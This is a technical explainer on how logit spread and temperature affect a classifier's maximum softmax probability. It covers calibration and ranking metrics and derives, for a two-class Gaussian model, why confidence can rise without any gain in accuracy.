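# Logit spread and maximum softmax probability: why wider logits raise a classifier's confidence, and how far that confidence can be trusted

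## Logits, softmax and confidence scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox" for a photograph. A neural-network classifier usually computes a probability for every class and picks the class with the highest. This highest probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and engineers widely read it as the network's confidence in its pick. Language models do the same calculation, treating every fragment of text that could come next as a class, so they have an MSP too.

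A classifier produces raw scores called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The further apart an input's logits are, the closer the maximum softmax probability (MSP) generally comes to 1. This follows from the softmax formula and holds whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong, so a high MSP alone does not show that the answer is right.

### From logits to probabilities

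A logit is the unbounded score that a classifier gives to one class. With K classes there are K logits, z_1 to z_K, and any of them may be negative. The softmax function exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results add to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.665. With K classes, the MSP can never fall below 1/K, because the largest probability is at least the average. An MSP of 0.5 is therefore the minimum for two classes, but 500 times the minimum for a thousand classes.

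Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a simple baseline for spotting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Some later researchers, including Rabanser (2025) in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, call it "softmax response".

Adding the same constant c to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by the same factor, e^c, which cancels. For example, logits of (102, 101, 100) give the same three probabilities as (2, 1, 0). The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so each extra unit of difference multiplies that ratio by about 2.72.

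With two classes there is only one difference, d = z_1 − z_2. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_1) gives

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = logistic(d)

The MSP is logistic(|d|), because the sign of d only determines which class is more probable. It is 0.5 at d = 0, where the classes tie, 0.731 at d = 1, 0.881 at d = 2 and 0.982 at d = 4.

Some systems release probabilities but not logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that log-probabilities can then be used in place of the logits to rescale the output. The logarithm of p_k equals z_k minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. That sum is the same for every class, so log-probabilities are logits with a constant subtracted, and the constant cancels in the softmax.

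### Spread, gap and temperature

Logit spread is the standard deviation of an input's logits across the classes. For (2, 1, 0), the mean is 1, the average squared deviation is 2/3 and the spread is 0.816. The top-two gap is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits, here 1. A wider spread doesn't always mean a larger gap. For example, (3, 3, 0) has a spread of 1.41 but a gap of zero. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) models logits as independent draws from one distribution and derives that the probability density of the top-two gap approaches a nonzero constant as the gap approaches zero, so near-ties at the top are not exceptionally rare.

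Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. Dividing the logits (2, 1, 0) by T = 0.5 gives (4, 2, 0) and raises the MSP from 0.665 to 0.867, while T = 2 gives (1, 0.5, 0) and lowers it to 0.506. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the limits. The MSP falls to 1/K as T grows without bound and, if one logit is strictly the largest, rises to 1 as T shrinks to zero. Dividing by T never changes the order of the logits, so the predicted class stays the same at every temperature.

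### Three quantities that share the name "logit variance"

"Logit variance" can mean any of three quantities, and a claim that it raises or lowers confidence may be true for one but not for another.

One kind of logit spread is the spread across the classes of a single input, as defined above. *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) trains a small network to imitate a larger one, and uses the standard deviation of each input's logits to set the temperature for that input.

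Logit spread can also mean how much a single class's logit varies across inputs, such as the standard deviation of the "cat" logit over many photographs. *LumiNet* (2023) computes this standard deviation for every class over a batch of inputs. We can infer very little about confidence from this number alone. If one photograph has logits (2, 1, 0) and another has (12, 11, 10), every class's logit varies widely between them, but the probabilities are identical. A broken network that returns (9, 0, 0) for every photograph has no variation across inputs, yet its MSP is 0.9998 each time.

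The remaining quantity is uncertainty about the logits of a single, fixed photograph. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) places a Gaussian distribution over the logits of each input, draws samples from it, passes each sample through the softmax and averages the resulting probabilities. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a related method in which the network computes both the mean and the covariance of the logits for each input. This variance can lower confidence. If d is certainly 2, the favoured class gets a probability of 0.881. If d is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its mean is still 2, but the averaged probability falls to (0.5 + 0.982)/2 = 0.741.

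Logit variance can refer to the spread across classes for one input or to the variation in one output as the input changes. Scaling up the logits increases their spread across classes and sharpens the softmax. For example, (4, 2, 0) has four times the variance of (2, 1, 0) and a sharper softmax. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) states that a larger logit variance flattens the softmax and so acts like a higher temperature. That would be backwards for the spread across classes, but the paper's formula uses the variance of one output across inputs, which does not by itself determine how sharp the softmax is.

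A simple Gaussian model draws every logit independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the spread across classes and the variation across inputs have the same typical size, σ (apart from a correction when K is small). This assumption makes derivations easier, but the photographs with logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) violate it.

### Stating the right level

People want a confidence score to match how often the classifier is right, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. They also want correct predictions to score higher than incorrect ones.

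Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo and colleagues' illustration is a hundred predictions with confidence 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Confidence is a continuous quantity, so hardly any two predictions share a value, and nobody can check the definition directly on finite data. The usual workaround sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions:

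ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where n_m of the n predictions fall in bin m. Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the bins: Guo and colleagues used 15, while *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses 10.

### Putting right answers above wrong ones

The common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For detecting mistakes, the positive cases are the correct answers. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a tie counts as half.

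AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because a language model's verbalized confidence is often on a distorted scale but may still rank answers well. AUROC also doesn't account for how common mistakes are, which Hendrycks and Gimpel consider a weakness when mistakes are far rarer or far more common than correct answers.

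Selective prediction, a practical use of confidence, gives a second way to measure ranking. The system answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this to cervical screening, keeping the predictions with the highest top probability and deferring the rest. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. A smaller area under this curve is better. For N predictions, the area is the average of the error rates among the most confident one, the most confident two, and so on up to all N, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out.

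### Ten predictions and two scores

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets seven right. Score A reports 0.70 every time. Score B reports a different pattern.

| Prediction | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | right | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
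| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because all ten predictions share a bin in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. But it can't help find the mistakes, because all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. The AUROC is therefore 50%, and abstaining on some inputs leaves the expected error rate at 30%.

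Score B wins all 21 pairs, for an AUROC of 100%. Its error rate is zero up to 70% coverage and then climbs through 12.5% and 22.2% to 30%, for an area of 0.065 against 0.30 for Score A. No ordering of these predictions could do better. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal curve as the yardstick for real systems. Yet the levels are badly off. Average confidence is 0.954 and accuracy is 0.70, so with ten equal bins the ECE is 0.254. (With twenty bins it is 0.276, which shows how much the binning matters on a small set.)

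Score B is easier to fix because a rescaling that keeps the order can lower its numbers towards the correct values, whereas no rescaling can separate ten identical numbers. The best-known order-preserving method is to fit a temperature on held-out data. Rabanser and Papernot note more generally that, at any given coverage, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which inputs are accepted.

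The ranking measures can also disagree with each other. If one of Score B's three mistakes moves to the top of the list, it ranks above all seven right answers, and the AUROC falls to 14/21, or 67%, still well above guessing. But every point on the risk–coverage curve now includes that mistake, and the area under the curve is 0.324, slightly worse than abstaining at random.

Real scores can also be well calibrated but rank cases poorly. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested probes for a rare kind of conflict in what language models know about facts that change over time. The ECE was below 0.02, but the AUROC ranged from only 0.47 to 0.66. When an event is rare, a score can achieve a low ECE largely by staying near the base rate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals and found ECEs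 between 0.036 and 0.043, with no statistically significant differences. Yet a signal based on the model's consensus had more than double the "resolution" of the confidence the model put into words, meaning that accuracy differed far more between high and low values of the consensus signal. This comparison is rough because the signals covered partly different sets of questions.

Ranking is enough for someone who wants to keep the best 70% of answers, but someone who fixes the threshold in advance also needs the level of the scores to be right. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c. Answering with a probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is at least 1 − c. This rule goes back to work by Chow in 1957, which Rabanser reviews. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8. With Score B, the classifier answers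 all ten times and makes three mistakes, for a total penalty of 3. With Score A, it abstains all ten times, for a total penalty of 2. A threshold of 0.935 on Score B would have reduced the penalty to 0.6, but finding that threshold requires examples with known answers.

### Unfamiliar inputs and kinds of uncertainty

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. The difference can be obvious, as when a network that learned handwritten digits is given a picture of a coat. It can also develop gradually. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) gives the example of a hospital whose mix of patients changes after the model is trained. Detecting such inputs is a separate task from detecting mistakes, but both tasks can use the same score and be evaluated with AUROC. When detecting mistakes, the positive cases are correct answers; when detecting out-of-distribution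 inputs, they are inputs from the same source as the training data.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate both with the digit network: a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but will not make the stroke less ambiguous. Researchers use the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they apply them to more concepts than two terms can distinguish. The MSP is a single number that does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so a value of 0.5 could come from either the ambiguous stroke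 or the picture of clothing.

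## Why stretching one set of logits raises the top probability

Stretching the fixed logits of a single input means multiplying them all by the same number β above 1, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/β. This always raises the MSP, unless all the logits are equal. Increasing the variance in a way that changes the logits' relative spacing may raise or lower the MSP.

### Gaps to the top logit

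Write M for the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^M gives

MSP = 1 / Σ_k e^(−(M − z_k))

where M − z_k is the gap between class k and the top. The top class has a gap of zero and contributes 1 to the sum. For logits (2, 1, 0) the gaps are 0, 1 and 2, the sum is 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503, and the MSP is 0.665. Widening any gap shrinks its term and so raises the MSP. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) uses this form to prove that an option's probability cannot fall when none of its leads over the alternatives shrinks.

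Multiplying the logits by β > 1 multiplies every gap by β. Gaps of zero stay at zero and the others widen, so the MSP rises unless every gap is zero. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove the same result in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*.

Face-recognition systems stretch their logits by design. Many score a photograph against each known person with a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so no gap between logits can exceed 2. With 10,000 people, the MSP could then never exceed about 0.0007. Engineers therefore multiply the cosines by a scale factor. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives 64 as a typical value. If the right person leads all 9,999 others by a cosine of 0.2, scaling by 64 widens the gap to 12.8 and raises the MSP to 0.973.

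This calculation holds the cosines fixed, but changing the factor before training produces a different network with different cosines. Li and colleagues found that, under a fixed training recipe, networks with a factor of 64 classified every training image correctly but grouped images of the same class less tightly than networks with a moderate factor.

Pearce and colleagues prove a version of the scaling result for a network's last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of "features", the numbers that the previous layer outputs. The proof treats each class's bias, a constant added to its logit, as the weight on one more feature. Scaling down the whole feature vector then shrinks every logit by the same factor, so the MSP falls. In a real network, the extra feature is always 1 and does not shrink with the rest, so large biases can make the MSP rise instead. For example, if the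 features contribute (1, 0) to two logits and the biases contribute (0, 3), the logits are (1, 3) and the MSP is 0.881. Halving the features changes the logits to (0.5, 3) and raises the MSP to 0.924. Pearce and colleagues found that biases tended to be small in the trained networks they examined.

### How fast the top probability rises

The logarithm of the MSP at stretch β is βM minus the logarithm of Σ_k e^(βz_k). The derivative of that second term is the mean of the logits weighted by their softmax probabilities, a standard result from statistical physics that *The Well-Tempered Classifier* restates as a lemma. Hence

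d(MSP)/dβ = MSP × (M − Σ_k p_k z_k)

where the p_k are the probabilities after stretching. The bracket is the top logit minus a weighted mean of all the logits, or equivalently the weighted mean gap. It cannot be negative. Softmax gives every class some probability, so the bracket is zero only if all the logits tie. For (2, 1, 0):

| β | MSP | Weighted mean gap | Rate of rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
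| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.680 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.425 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.149 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The rate increases slightly before it falls, and this early acceleration is much stronger with many classes. If one logit leads K − 1 equal ones by g, the MSP is logistic(βg − ln(K−1)), an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the MSP is 0.5. With a thousand classes, the MSP reaches 0.5 only when the stretched lead, βg, reaches 6.9. But the proportional gain always shrinks as β grows, unless all the logits tie, because the second derivative of log MSP with respect to β is minus the softmax-weighted variance of the logits.

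Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the same derivative and the same strict rise for a model of decision-making in which the logits are the values of the available options and β is the chooser's sensitivity to value. Helzner also notes that an option below the top need not lose probability steadily as β increases. The derivative of its probability with respect to β is p_k times (z_k minus the weighted mean), which is positive while z_k exceeds that mean. With logits (2, 1.5, 0), the second class's probability rises from 0.333 at β = 0 to 0.363 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.265 at β = 2.

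The distribution as a whole still becomes more concentrated. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* cites a 1965 theorem by Marshall and Olkin, which implies that the combined probability of the top two classes, the top three, and so on never falls as β grows. The theorem covers one softmax at a time. If β rises for every input in a dataset, the average MSP rises too, but the class probabilities averaged across the dataset may become more or less even.

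Something similar happens when a language model applies the same β to each successive piece of text. The paper's example is a toy model that writes two symbols, each 0 or 1. The first symbol is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first was 1, and 0.01 if it was 0. Stretching makes the first symbol more likely to be 1, which is when the second is hard to predict. The entropy of the pair, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the four possible outputs, rises from 1.053 at β = 2 to 1.077 at β = 10, even though each softmax becomes sharper.

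### The limits of stretching

As with temperature, the MSP rises from 1/K at β = 0 towards 1 as β grows without bound, provided one logit is larger than all the others. If m logits tie at the top, their m terms in the sum stay at 1, and the MSP rises only towards 1/m, so stretching (3, 3, 0) never raises it above 0.5. If the top logits are nearly tied, the MSP still approaches 1 but needs a much larger β. For (3, 2.99, 0), it reaches 0.9 at a β of about 220.

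*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) gives these limits for a language model's choice of the next token. It also treats the derivative above as motion over time, but wrongly states that the motion settles at the ordinary softmax distribution. Starting from equal probabilities, the motion passes through that distribution and continues towards putting all the probability on the token with the top logit.

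### Why a larger variance is not enough

Stretching the logits by β multiplies their variance by β², so for one fixed shape, more variance means a higher MSP. When two sets of logits have different shapes, the one with more variance doesn't necessarily have the higher MSP.

| Logits | Variance | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 4.69 | 0.980 |
| (5, 5, −5, −5) | 25 | 0.500 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.67 | 0.665 |
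| (0.9, −0.44, −0.9) | 0.58 | 0.700 |

The second row has more than five times the variance of the first but about half the MSP, because its variance comes from the distance between two pairs of logits, with no gap between the top two. The last two rows, reordered here, come from Pearce and colleagues, who built them to show that turning a feature vector away from the nearest class direction can raise confidence. They also show that variance can fall while MSP rises. The top logit's gap to the lowest logit narrows from 2 to 1.8, but its gap to the runner-up widens from 1 to 1.34, and the runner-up has the larger term in the sum.

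How much freedom does a given variance leave? Suppose K logits have standard deviation s. If one of them stands at a distance g from the other K − 1, which are all equal, then the variance is g²(K−1)/K², so

g = sK / √(K−1)

The MSP is highest when the odd logit is above the rest and lowest when it is below them:

1 / (K−1 + e^(−g)) ≤ MSP ≤ 1 / (1 + (K−1)e^(−g))

The upper end follows from two facts. First, for a given average gap between the top logit and the others, the sum of e^(−gap) is smallest when the gaps are equal, because the exponential is convex. Second, the average gap cannot exceed g, because any differences among the other logits account for part of the variance.

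For the lower end, let a be the largest gap, and let t be the sum of all the gaps divided by a, so that t is at least 1. Because the exponential is convex, e^(−gap) lies on or below the straight line from 1 at a gap of zero to e^(−a) at a gap of a, so the sum in the MSP formula is at most K − t(1 − e^(−a)). Each squared gap is at most a times the gap, and combining this with the fixed variance gives t ≥ (g/a)². If a is at least g, then t(1 − e^(−a)) is at least 1 − e^(−g) because t ≥ 1. If a is smaller than g, the same inequality follows from t ≥ (g/a)², because (1 − e^(−a))/a² falls as a grows. In both cases the sum is at most K − 1 + e^(−g).

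For four classes and s = 5, g is 11.55 and the MSP can be anywhere from 0.333 to 0.99997. Raising s further barely moves the lower end, which starts at 1/K when s is zero and never exceeds 1/(K−1). With a thousand classes, no amount of variance guarantees an MSP above about 0.00101, but a standard deviation of only 0.29 gives an MSP of 0.9 if it all comes from one logit that is 9.1 above the rest.

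*CosFace* (2018), a paper on face recognition, in effect inverts the upper limit on the top probability to find the smallest scale factor that allows a desired value P. In the favourable case where the classes point as far apart as possible and every photograph lines up exactly with its own class, that factor is ((K−1)/K) · ln((K−1)P/(1−P)). For P = 0.9 and K = 10,000 people, the factor must be at least 11.4, well below the usual 64.

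### Other ways to measure the spread

The effect of adding classes depends on which measure of spread stays fixed. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, use the range δ, the largest logit minus the smallest, and prove that no softmax probability over K classes can exceed e^δ/K. At a fixed range, confidence must therefore eventually fall as classes are added. They study attention, a step in which a language model uses a softmax to divide weight among the pieces of text it has read. On a file of about 4,000 pieces, they measured an average range of 5.69 across the attention heads (the separate units that each perform this step) of Google's Gemma 2B. At that range the bound is 0.074, and the exact maximum, 1/(1 + (K−1)e^(−δ)), is 0.069. The widest head had a range of 14.78, which allows a maximum probability of 0.998.

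A fixed standard deviation has no such effect, because g grows roughly as s√K and one logit can stand further out as the number of classes rises. With s = 1:

| Classes | Lowest MSP | Highest MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.323 | 0.770 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.757 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | above 0.999999 |

Wei and colleagues instead fix the length of the logit vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. Their training method, LogitNorm, sets this length to 1/τ for a chosen τ. Their lower bound on the training loss implies that the MSP is at most 1/(1 + (K−1)e^(−2/τ)), which is 0.451 for ten classes and τ = 1. This bound is valid but loose, because a vector of length 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/√K, which limits g to 1.054 and the MSP to 0.242. The difference hardly matters at τ = 0.04, their default for CIFAR-10 (a standard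 set of small photographs in ten classes), because both maximums are almost exactly 1.

The lowest and highest MSP in the table are equal only for two classes. Two logits with standard deviation s are always 2s apart, so the MSP is exactly logistic(2s) and always rises with variance. With three or more classes, any rule that links variance to confidence also needs an assumption about how the logits are distributed, such as that they are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution.

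## Two classes: the Gaussian derivation in full

The two-class Gaussian model draws two logits, z_1 and z_2, independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected MSP, averaged over many such pairs, is close to 0.5 when σ is small and rises towards 1 as σ grows, whether or not the logits are related to the right answer. This steady rise depends on the two logits having the same mean. If one class has a higher mean, increasing the variance first lowers the expected MSP and then raises it.

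### From two logits to one difference

The MSP of a pair depends only on the difference d = z_1 − z_2. The equal means cancel, so d has mean zero. The variances of independent quantities add even when one is subtracted from the other, so d has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². A difference of independent normal variables is itself normal. Hence

d ~ N(0, 2σ²)

and the standard deviation of d is √2·σ. The MSP is logistic(|d|), as before. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, makes the same reduction to one normal difference, and notes that it doesn't carry over to more than two classes, where several differences matter at once.

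Subtracting the minimum of ½ from the logistic function gives

logistic(x) − ½ = (1 − e^(−x)) / (2(1 + e^(−x))) = ½ tanh(x/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that passes through 0 and runs from −1 to 1. The expected MSP is therefore

E[MSP] = ½ + ½ E[tanh(|d|/2)]

This average has no simple closed formula, but it is easy to compute numerically.

### Why the average always rises with σ

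We can write d as √2·σ·g, where g is a standard normal variable. If we raise σ while holding each draw of g fixed, every difference grows in magnitude by the same factor. Every pair's MSP therefore rises unless its two logits tie exactly, which has probability zero, so the average MSP rises too.

Calculus gives the rate. The derivative of logistic(x) is logistic(x)·(1 − logistic(x)), so with p = logistic(√2·σ·|g|),

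dE[MSP]/dσ = √2 · E[ |g| · p(1 − p) ]

We can take the derivative inside the expectation because √2·|g|·p(1 − p) never exceeds √2·|g|/4, which has a finite mean. The quantity in the brackets is positive whenever g is not zero, so the expected MSP increases strictly in σ.

Differentiating again gives 2·E[g²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)], which is negative because p is above ½ whenever g is not zero. Each further unit of σ therefore adds less to the expected MSP than the one before. The first unit adds 0.225 and the second adds 0.103, while the five units from σ = 5 to σ = 10 add only 0.037 in total.

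### Small and large spreads

For small σ, the differences are small and tanh(|d|/2) is close to |d|/2, so the expected MSP is about ½ + E|d|/4. The mean absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which makes E|d| equal to 2σ/√π. Hence

E[MSP] ≈ ½ + σ/(2√π) = ½ + 0.282σ

For large σ, it is easier to work with the shortfall from certainty, 1 − MSP = 1/(1 + e^(|d|)). This is negligible unless |d| is within a few units of zero. Over that narrow range, the probability density of |d| is almost flat, at its value at zero, 1/(σ√π). The average shortfall is then about that density times the area under 1/(1 + e^x) from zero to infinity, which is ln 2. Hence

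E[MSP] ≈ 1 − ln 2/(σ√π) = 1 − 0.391/σ

For every σ, the first approximation is a strict upper bound, because tanh(x/2) is less than x/2 for positive x, and the second is a strict lower bound, because the density of |d| is highest at zero.

| σ | Expected MSP | Upper bound, ½ + 0.282σ | Lower bound, 1 − 0.391/σ | Pairs with MSP above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.218 | 0.2% |
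| 1 | 0.725 | 0.782 | 0.609 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.828 | above 1 | 0.804 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.924 | above 1 | 0.922 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.961 | above 1 | 0.961 | 88% |

The expected MSP approaches 1 slowly as σ grows, reaching 0.9 at a σ of about 3.7 and 0.99 at about 39. For a single pair of logits, by contrast, the shortfall from 1 shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. At σ = 5 the mean gap is 5.64, and a pair with exactly that gap has an MSP of 0.996, but the average over all pairs is only 0.924. Pairs with nearly equal logits lower the average, and their share falls only in proportion to 1/σ. At σ = 10, about 5.6% of pairs are still less than one unit apart, and none of those has an MSP above 0.731.

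The last column of the table comes from the normal distribution of d. An MSP above 0.9 means that one class has more than nine times the probability of the other, so |d| must exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The chance of this is 2(1 − Φ(2.197/(√2·σ))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, derive the one-sided version of this formula for recommendation systems that use softmax attention to divide weight among the items in a user's history. To isolate influences that no platform records, such as the user's mood, they treat the logits behind those weights as Gaussian noise. The chance that one item gets at least c times the weight of another then rises strictly with the variance, for any c above 1. So noise alone can make one past purchase look like the main explanation for the next. In a long history, an item can far outweigh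 another and still hold little of the total weight, but two classes share all the probability between them, so a lopsided ratio always means a high MSP.

### Correlated and unequal logits

The derivation used independence and equal variances only to find the variance of d. If the two logits have different variances or are correlated, and their joint distribution is still normal with equal means, then d is still normal with mean zero. Its variance is

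Var(d) = Var(z_1) + Var(z_2) − 2·Cov(z_1, z_2)

Han and colleagues give this general form in their proof. Every result above then applies with σ replaced by √(Var(d)/2).

Correlation between the logits can greatly change the expected MSP. Two independent logits, each with a standard deviation of 5, give an expected MSP of 0.924. If their correlation is instead 0.96, Var(d) is 50 − 48 = 2, the same as for independent logits with σ = 1, and the expected MSP falls to 0.725. Both logits still vary widely across inputs, but they mostly move together, and shared movement doesn't affect the softmax. With a correlation of −1, Var(d) is 4σ², the same as for independent logits with a standard deviation 1.41 times as large.

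How the variance is split between the logits makes no difference. Independent logits with variances of 49 and 1 have the same Var(d) as two logits with variance 25 each, so they also give 0.924. A classifier that outputs a single score, with the other class's logit fixed at zero, gives the same result if the score's variance is 50.

### Confidence without accuracy

The derivation doesn't use the correct label. Suppose the label is independent of both logits. By symmetry, each class has the higher logit half the time, so the classifier is right half the time, even if one label is much more common than the other. Accuracy stays at 50% for every σ, while the expected MSP rises towards 100% as σ grows.

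Keeping only the most confident answers doesn't raise accuracy. The size of d determines the confidence and its sign determines the prediction, and in this model the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative at any size. Predictions with an MSP of 0.99 are therefore right 50% of the time, as are those with an MSP of 0.51. The AUROC for detecting mistakes is 50%. The expected calibration error is the expected MSP minus 0.5, which is 0.225 at σ = 1 and 0.461 at σ = 10.

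The same logits could also belong to an excellent classifier. If we draw the true class at random for each pair generated at σ = 5, making it class 1 with probability logistic(d), the classifier is perfectly calibrated and its accuracy equals its expected MSP, 92.4%. Labeling the same pairs differently could make the accuracy 100% or zero. The distribution of the logits therefore determines the average confidence but not the accuracy, which depends on how the logits relate to the labels.

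Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, had to specify the relation between logits and labels separately. They modelled a network's logits as independent zero-mean Gaussians whose variance grows during training, which reproduces how a network's probabilities move from nearly even to nearly certain. In their main simulation, with ten classes and σ = 15, the highest probability averaged 0.94. They then assigned labels to the random probabilities so that the simulated accuracy was 0.95. The highest probability would still have averaged 0.94 if the labels had given an accuracy of 0.10.

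An untrained network can make confident predictions that carry no information about the class. Its weights are usually random. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so if the last layer's weights are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance and its biases are zero, the logits for a given set of features are independent normal variables with equal variance. This is the model above, with expectations taken over random initializations. He initialization, a common choice, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of features, so σ² is twice the mean squared feature. If the mean squared feature is 1, σ is 1.41 and an untrained two-class network has an expected MSP of 0.778.

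Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, tested untrained networks, the smallest of which had two inputs, ten hidden units and two classes. Its confidence varied widely across the input space and was too high overall, and other random initializations gave the same result. An untrained ten-class image network was also overconfident, and it favoured some classes over others when given random noise. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, likewise report that large untrained networks tend to give high probabilities to a few classes and near-zero probabilities to the rest.

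This favouritism departs from the simple model. One network applies the same random weights to every input, so its differences d are not independent across photographs and may mostly have the same sign. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, a network that always picks class 1 is still right 50% of the time.

Cheon and Paik's remedy was to train the network briefly on random noise with random labels before showing it any real data. Because the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the network can learn only how common each label is. With two equally common labels, the training loss is lowest when d is zero for every input, so this step shrinks Var(d) and brings confidence down towards 50%. Cheon and Paik also call random initialization an underlying cause of overconfidence in trained networks. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), says only that it "may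 be" a fundamental cause. The experiments support the cautious wording better, since they used small networks and simple tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

### When one class has a higher mean

Equal means describe a classifier with no systematic preference between the classes, but a useful classifier should give "cat" the higher logit on average for a clear photograph of a cat. Let d be normal with mean 3 and standard deviation s, where s is √2·σ if the logits are independent with equal variances. Class 1 has the higher mean, and the last column shows how often the classifier is right if class 1 is the true class.

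| s | Expected MSP | Accuracy if class 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.931 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.895 | 93.3% |
| 3 | 0.890 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 0.910 | 72.6% |
| 10 | 0.948 | 61.8% |
| 20 | 0.973 | 56.0% |

The expected MSP falls from 0.953 to a minimum of about 0.889 near s = 2.7, then rises. It returns to 0.953 near s = 11.1, where accuracy has fallen from 100% to about 61%, and tends to 1 as s grows further.

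The fall happens because the logistic function is concave above zero, so it flattens as d grows. Increasing d from 3 therefore raises confidence less than decreasing it by the same amount lowers confidence. If d is equally likely to be 0 or 6, the MSP is either 0.5 or 0.998 and averages 0.749, compared with 0.953 at d = 3. Daunizeau's second-order approximation for the average of a logistic function also applies here when s is small, because d is then almost never negative. It gives an expected MSP of about 0.953 − 0.020s², or 0.932 at s = 1, close to the exact 0.931.

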